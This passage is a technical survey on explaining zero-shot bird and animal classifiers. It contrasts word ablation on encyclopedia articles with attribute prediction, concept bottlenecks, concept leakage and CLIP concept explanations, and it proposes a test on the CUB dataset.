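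*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) makes this comparison with image regions instead of words. The model answered 83.8% of questions about images correctly. Masking the regions with the most attention reduced accuracy to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions reduced it only to 77.7%. This model evidently relied on the regions that received the most attention.

For words, the test needs the same two precautions as the 2015 word lists: a comparison with random words that have similar tf-idf values, and separate photographs for choosing and testing the words. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) applies both precautions to the 144 attention heads of a language model. The researchers selected five heads on one part of the data and measured their effect on the rest, where it clearly exceeded the effects of 1,000 random draws. Separate photographs matter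 especially when ablation is one of the rankings being compared, because the word it ranks first has, by definition, the largest single-word drop on the photographs used for ranking.

No study of a document-based classifier seems to have compared top-ranked words with random ones in this way. *Less is more* removed the lowest-ranked words, and *MADS* used label lists, not attention weights, to choose which words to delete.

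The closest evidence comes from another experiment in *MADS*, which removed the class names, which are among the most attended words in *I2DFormer*. Without them, that model's combined score for seen and unseen classes (the harmonic mean of the two accuracies) fell from 46.7% to 38.1% for birds and from 53.8% to 41.7% for flowers. So the names seem to matter, though the experiment did not remove random words for comparison. It also does not show whether "tiger stripes" or "ruby-crowned" matters.

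## How the results compare with attribute-based explanations

Word ablation produces a list of words, and the reader has to guess what each one referred to. An attribute-based classifier uses properties that people have already defined, such as "has a red crown", so a user can trace a prediction back to them.

### Direct attribute prediction

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) introduced the classic version, called direct attribute prediction, in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*. The classifier predicts each attribute from the photograph and then picks the class whose attribute list best fits the predictions. With M attributes, as Xian and colleagues write it,

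score of class c for image x = the product, over m = 1 to M, of p(aₘ | x) / p(aₘ).

Here aₘ is the value of attribute m on the class's list, "yes" or "no". The numerator is the probability that a predictor trained on seen classes assigns to that value given the photograph. The denominator is the share of seen classes with that value, so a rare attribute counts for more when the predictor finds it.

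Suppose a photograph shows a bobolink, and the candidates are the bobolink and the bronzed cowbird. With invented numbers:

| Attribute | Probability from the image | Share of seen species | Bobolink | Bronzed cowbird | Bobolink ÷ cowbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black breast | 0.9 | 0.3 | yes: 0.9/0.3 = 3 | yes: 0.9/0.3 = 3 | 1 |
| Yellow nape | 0.6 | 0.1 | yes: 0.6/0.1 = 6 | no: 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 | 13.5 |
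| Red eyes | 0.2 | 0.1 | no: 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 | yes: 0.2/0.1 = 2 | 0.44 |
| Product | | | 16 | 2.7 | 6 |

The classifier picks the bobolink because of the nape. The black breast triples both species' scores, so it doesn't help the classifier choose between them, although it would rule out a white-breasted species. The eyes count slightly against the bobolink, because a probability of 0.2 is still twice the usual rate.

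Multiplying the factors treats the attributes as independent, so a black breast and a black belly count as two pieces of evidence even if nearly every bird with one has the other. The predictors are also trained to recognise attributes rather than species, and predictors that do this well may not be the best for identifying species. Xian and colleagues note that direct attribute prediction does worse than methods that learn to match images to whole attribute lists.

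### Concept bottlenecks

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, keep the two steps but learn both. One network scores the image for each attribute, called a concept, and a second network turns these scores into a class. The second network learns from labelled photographs of every class it has to name. An ordinary concept bottleneck model therefore can't recognise unseen classes, as Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*.

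The main attraction is that a person can correct a concept and watch the prediction change. In the example in the table above, a birdwatcher might see that the nape is actually brown and lower the nape concept's probability from 0.6 to 0.05. The ratio in the last row then falls from 6 to 0.21, and the answer changes to the cowbird. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) adds in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that corrections can serve as hints. A radiologist could tell the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs before it makes a prediction.

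Correcting an attribute changes the value the model uses for one photograph, whereas word ablation changes the description of a class and leaves the photographs unchanged. Both are interventions, so they give better evidence of what the model relies on than a list of unaltered attribute scores.

### Point by point

| | Pseudo-attributes | Attributes and concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the vocabulary | The writers of the articles | Researchers or experts, and lately language models |
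| Labels needed | The species in each test photograph | The species, and usually a value for every attribute |
| Meaning of each unit | A word without its sentence | A named property, often checked against photographs |
| What the explanation covers | Performance on a whole class | The prediction for one photograph |
| Reliance that nobody anticipated | Can show up if the article contains a word for it | Can't show up under its own name |

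Labelling the attributes in the 2011 version of the bird dataset takes about 3.7 million judgements, one for each of 312 attributes in each of 11,788 photographs. Word ablation needs none of these, but someone still has to identify the bird in each test photograph.

Attributes have to be labelled, but each one then has an explicit value. An article may mention red only because the bird lacks it, or because the female or a related species has it, whereas an attribute list would record "red crown: no".

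Attribute lists can still mislabel birds when males and females look different. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines the bird labels in the Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) dataset. Most concept bottlenecks use a processed version of the dataset with 112 of the 312 attributes. A majority vote over a species' photographs sets each value, and every photograph of the species gets the same list. If most bobolink photographs show black males, the brown females also get the label "black breast".

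Each kind of explanation can be partly converted into the other. As with FIxLIP, averaging an attribute's contributions over many photographs describes a class, and measuring how one image's score changes when a word is removed describes a single photograph.

Word ablation is clearly better at finding unexpected cues. "Tanager" points to a reliance on related species, and a word such as "belong", which *Less is more* traced to the habits of Wikipedia editors, points to a flaw in the documents. Neither word is among the 312 attributes. An attribute-based classifier doesn't use articles, so editors' habits can't affect it. It can still rely on a resemblance to related species, but its explanation would show this as a high score for an attribute such as "yellow nape".

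### When an attribute score contains more than the attribute

Indirect attribute prediction, an alternative from the same 2009 work, makes this substitution by design. It estimates how much a photograph resembles each seen class, then looks up those classes' attributes. A photograph can get a high score for "black breast" because the bird resembles a cowbird, even if a branch hides its breast.

A direct predictor can learn the same shortcut from labels that are identical for every photograph of a species. Saralajew and colleagues note that a model could recognise the species by any means, look up its attribute list and get every concept right. They found that the species-level labels matched the original annotations, in which one person had judged each photograph, on only about 82% of image-attribute pairs. They argue that a predictor with much higher accuracy on the species-level labels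 must be predicting what is typical of the species, including features that aren't visible.

Information can also pass through the exact values of the scores. Suppose a bottleneck gives bobolinks 0.91 for "black breast" and cowbirds 0.97. Both values mean "yes" to a reader, but the second network can learn to tell the species apart by the difference. Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga defines it with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If C is the true value of an attribute, Ĉ the model's representation of it and Y the class, task leakage occurs when

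I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

The model's score then contains more information about the species than the true attribute would. A score can also leak information about a different attribute, for example if the "black breast" score is slightly higher for birds with a thick bill.

Saralajew and colleagues estimated how much leakage could matter on the bird dataset. They trained classifiers to name the species in each photograph from human annotations instead of the image. The best of three types, a small neural network, got 37.5% right. Widely used concept bottlenecks have reported accuracies above 70% on the same dataset, so the annotated attributes alone can't account for their accuracy. The 37.5% isn't a strict limit, because the annotations contain errors and an image can show shades of a colour that a yes-or-no label can't express. But if the bottlenecks used only the named attributes, these two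 limitations would have to explain a gap of more than 30 percentage points.

In a further experiment, Saralajew and colleagues restricted an image network so that each of its features depended on only a small patch of the photograph. A separate classifier's accuracy at identifying species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to the figure for human annotations. This suggests that much of the extra information had come from features covering larger parts of the image. Even the restricted network often used the head as a substitute for the body, wings or tail when it was trained on species-level labels. In another type of model, covering the relevant part of the bird hardly changed the concept scores.

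Results from other tests vary with the model's design. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the photographs, much like the decoy words proposed earlier for bird articles, so accuracy that remains after shuffling suggests leakage. The paper finds no sign of leakage in its own model but strong leakage in a "label-free" bottleneck, which uses concepts written by a language model.

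*Measuring What Matters* (2026) instead measures leakage as how much more each predicted concept reveals about the class than its true value does. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, and a version that models uncertainty scored 0.108. A model that predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts had the lowest score, 0.002. Its concepts barely leak, but they also don't produce its prediction, so a low leakage score doesn't prove that an explanation is good. All of these values come from a single training run.

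Espinosa Zarlenga thinks the field is too hostile to leakage. Real concept lists are incomplete, and a model restricted to them can't be accurate if a crucial property is missing, such as scales for recognising reptiles. Some leakage can fill the gap, and corrections can still work well if the model is trained for them. This is a good argument for tolerating leakage in a system meant to make accurate predictions with a person's help, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know what the classifier relies on. If the score for "yellow nape" also contains information about the bill, its contribution to the prediction overstates the importance of the nape.

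### Removing attributes

A researcher can ablate attributes as well as words, so the two methods can be compared on the same scale. In direct attribute prediction, the researcher ablates an attribute by leaving out its factor. Without "yellow nape", the bobolink in the example scores 2.7 and the cowbird 6, so the classifier misclassifies the photograph. To measure the class's sensitivity to an attribute, the researcher leaves it out for every test photograph, ranks the photographs again by bobolink score and records the drop in PR-AUC.

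In a classifier that matches images to whole attribute lists, the list takes the place of the tf-idf vector, and the only change the 2015 procedure needs is to replace an attribute's value with its average over the seen species instead of 0. Unlike a 0 in a tf-idf vector, a 0 in an attribute list means that the bird lacks the property, so setting "black breast" to 0 for the bobolink would give the classifier a false description.

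Many of the 312 attributes overlap, much as synonyms do in text, so a classifier that loses "black breast" may still have "black belly" and "black throat". Removing all the colours of one body part together, or one colour from all parts, would show more than removing single attributes.

The drops also need adjusting for how well each classifier performs. Suppose removing an attribute lowers PR-AUC from 0.60 to 0.54, while removing a word from a document-based classifier lowers it from 0.10 to 0.07. Removing the attribute causes the larger drop, but that drop is only about 10% of the classifier's advantage over chance, compared with about 34% for the word.

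Ablation measures the combined effect of all the information in an attribute score, including leaked information. A large drop in performance therefore shows that the classifier relies on the score, but not that it relies on the attribute itself. For an attribute that describes a bird's nape, covering the nape in the photographs would help to show whether the classifier uses that part of the image.

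### The accuracy gap

Attributes have usually produced more accurate bird classifiers than documents. Ba and colleagues conceded this for their own system, and *Less is more* collected the results available in 2016. Here they are alongside figures from two papers published in 2025, Ye, Gowda and colleagues' *Interpretable Zero-shot Learning with Infinite Class Concepts* and *MADS*:

| Figures from | Information about each class | Unseen birds | Unseen animals |
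|---|---|---|---|
| *Less is more* | Graded attributes | 50.1% | 66.7% |
| *Less is more* | Yes-or-no attributes | 37.8% | 52.0% |
| *Less is more* | Wikipedia articles | 29.0% | 66.5% |
| Ye and colleagues | Attributes, matched to images | 72.0–78.9% | 68.4–70.7% |
| Ye and colleagues | Attributes, used to generate image features | 62.8–87.5% | 82.5–87.3% |
| Ye and colleagues | Documents | 42.1–45.4% | 73.6–76.4% |
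| *MADS* | Encyclopedia articles and language-model text | 57.6% | 86.7% |

The top two rows show the same method with two kinds of attributes. A graded attribute records how strongly a property applies to a species, and this grading accounts for 12 of the 21 points that separate graded attributes from Wikipedia on birds. The method also mattered, since another system with graded attributes reached only 30.4%.

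The older and newer figures aren't directly comparable. The 2016 results use earlier image networks and an older division into seen and unseen classes, while both 2025 papers use the division that Xian and colleagues designed to avoid overlap with ImageNet. The systems in the 2025 figures may also use different image features. *MADS* uses a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, trained on ImageNet. With those features, one method designed to locate attributes in photographs scored 20.7% on birds when given documents instead of attributes, while Ye and colleagues list it at 72.0% with attributes.

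The gap is smaller on animals. In 2016, Wikipedia articles almost matched the graded attributes in the table, although the system that reached only 30.4% on birds got 76.3% on animals with graded attributes. In Ye and colleagues' table, documents do better on animals than the attribute methods that match lists to images. (The paper's text reverses this pattern, putting documents ahead on birds, but the table contradicts it.) *Less is more* suggests that Wikipedia articles may not capture the subtle differences between bird species, and better sources such as birdwatching articles might help. *MADS* uses birdwatching articles from AllAboutBirds, although its other changes also contribute to its higher accuracy.

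Attributes also have an advantage unrelated to language. Ye and colleagues explain that people mark whether each property appears in photographs of a class, and the class's value for that property is the average of these marks. Someone has therefore looked at photographs of the "unseen" bird, and the bird dataset's annotations cover even the test photographs. An encyclopedia article is written by people who knew the species but not those particular photographs.

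An attribute-based system can be accurate without providing an explanation in terms of attributes. The systems with the highest scores use the attribute lists to generate artificial image features for the unseen classes, then train an ordinary classifier on these features. That classifier never predicts whether a photograph shows a particular attribute, such as a yellow nape. To test an attribute's importance, a researcher would have to change the list, generate new features and retrain the classifier.

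### Explaining CLIP through concepts

EZPC, the method in Ozdemir and colleagues' paper, tries to give CLIP the kind of explanation that a concept bottleneck offers without losing its ability to handle new classes. It uses a matrix A with one column for each of several thousand concepts, such as "has feathers". Multiplying CLIP's image vector v by A gives the image's concept scores, and multiplying the class name's text vector t by A gives the class's:

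score = the sum over concepts j of (vA)ⱼ × (tA)ⱼ.

If a photograph scores 0.3 for "a red crest" and the class "cardinal" scores 0.4 for it, the concept adds their product, 0.12, to the total. Since the total is a sum, removing a concept lowers it by exactly that concept's contribution.

Each column of A starts as CLIP's text vector for its concept. During training, one penalty holds the columns close to their starting values so that they keep their meaning, and a second holds the predicted probabilities close to CLIP's. A number λ sets the weight of the second penalty.

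EZPC's accuracy is close to CLIP's on most datasets. When the candidates included both seen and unseen birds, EZPC correctly identified 47.3% of the unseen birds, compared with 48.1% for CLIP. On the full ImageNet, however, EZPC's combined score for seen and unseen classes was 48.1%, compared with 53.0% for CLIP.

The explanations are less reliable than the accuracy suggests. Ozdemir and colleagues report that a photograph of the sea activated the concepts "a hammock" and "a paddleboard", which are associated with the sea but weren't in the picture. The top concepts for the cardinal included "a red crest on the head" but also "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs. The researchers suggest noise in CLIP's representation or gaps in the concept vocabulary as possible causes.

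They call the explanations faithful because the contributions add up to the score that decides the prediction. That is true of EZPC's own predictions, but EZPC only approximates CLIP. Raising λ generally improved accuracy, but at λ = 100 unrelated concepts appeared among the top ones. The columns can evidently stop representing the concepts they are named after when this helps to reproduce CLIP's answers, much like leakage in a concept bottleneck.

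There are also more concepts than independent directions in the space, since the CLIP model used in the main tests has vectors with 1,024 entries and the ImageNet vocabulary alone contains 4,751 concepts. The concept scores must therefore overlap. For example, the scores for "a red crest on the head" and "a red head" partly count the same evidence twice.

Ozdemir and colleagues also checked where in a photograph the model responds to a concept. For the indigo bunting, the strongest response to "a blue-gray body" fell on the bird in 96.7% of images, compared with 1.7% for "a red face". This is encouraging, but it covers only one species. A response anywhere on the bird also counts as correct, so the test can't show whether the model responded to the body or substituted the head, a substitution that Saralajew and colleagues found.

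### Open-ended concepts

Ye and colleagues enlarge the vocabulary instead. They ask a language model for 100 simple visual concepts of at most three words for each class, and repeat the request five times for birds and animals. They group similar phrases, such as "hairy" and "furry", and then choose groups by two criteria:

- Transferability: the concept applies to many classes, so a classifier can learn it from seen classes and use it on unseen ones.
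- Discriminability: the concept points strongly to a limited set of classes, so it helps to tell them apart.

"Horn" fails the first test if only giraffes have horns, and "furry" fails the second if every candidate animal has fur. For birds, 200 of 500 groups remain.

A word found only in the bobolink's article would be a poor choice by these criteria, because it is perfectly distinctive but not transferable.

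The new concepts supplement the human attributes. Adding them to the strongest attribute-based system in the comparison raised accuracy on unseen birds from 87.5% to 87.9%. A simpler system improved from 73.5% to 76.6% on birds and from 69.6% to 76.6% on animals. The gain may be larger on animals because that dataset has only 85 human attributes, which could leave out more useful information.

This approach makes it more likely that an explanation has a word for what the classifier uses. But the values come from counting how often the language model mentioned a concept for a class, and nobody checks them against photographs. The values resemble pseudo-attributes in this respect, although a phrase such as "long neck" is easier to interpret than a single word.

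### A direct test on the bird dataset

Nobody can tell from a few examples how closely pseudo-attributes resemble real attributes, but the bird dataset contains what is needed to measure it. A test could work as follows:

1. Train a document-based classifier on 150 species and run word ablation on the articles of the other 50.
2. For each unseen species, choose the five most sensitive words on half of its photographs, and check on the other half that their removal still lowers PR-AUC.
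3. Before looking at the results, write a list that links words to the 312 attributes. "Purplish", for instance, would link to every attribute with the colour purple.
4. Count how many of the 250 sensitive words link to any attribute, and how many link to one that is true of the species.
5. Repeat the count with random words from the same articles that have similar tf-idf values.

If 15% of random words link to a true attribute, chance would produce about 38 matches among 250 words, with a standard deviation of about 6. About 50 or more matches would then be good evidence that ablation picks out attribute-like words. Related species share words, so the real uncertainty would be somewhat larger.

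The looser count in step 4 includes words that link to any attribute, while the stricter count includes only those that link to an attribute this bird has. A "red" that comes from a comparison with another species may be in the first count but not the second. If many words are in only the first count, ablation is identifying words about appearance that don't describe this bird.

A further control is to match the bobolink's words against the cardinal's attributes. If they fit about as well as they fit the bobolink's own, the method finds colour words in general rather than the bobolink's colours. The original 312 attributes suit this test better than the 112 in the processed version, because the processed version leaves out attributes that few species have, which are the most likely to distinguish a bird.

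The classifier could be much better than the one from 2015 and still use tf-idf vectors. In *MADS*, tf-idf vectors reached 39.9% on unseen birds with modern image features, while three other ways of turning the documents into numbers scored between 22.6% and 29.0%.

The name "pseudo-attribute" suggests that a list of sensitive words can stand in for a list of attributes, and the test measures how far this is true. A low match rate wouldn't mean that ablation had failed, because the classifier may really depend on words such as "tanager".

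Ba and colleagues don't report such a test, and neither do *Less is more*, *MADS* or Ye and colleagues. *Less is more* comes closest, noting that many of its top-weighted words agree with human attributes in the animal dataset. However, it gives no count and no comparison with random words, and it identified those words by learned weights rather than ablation.
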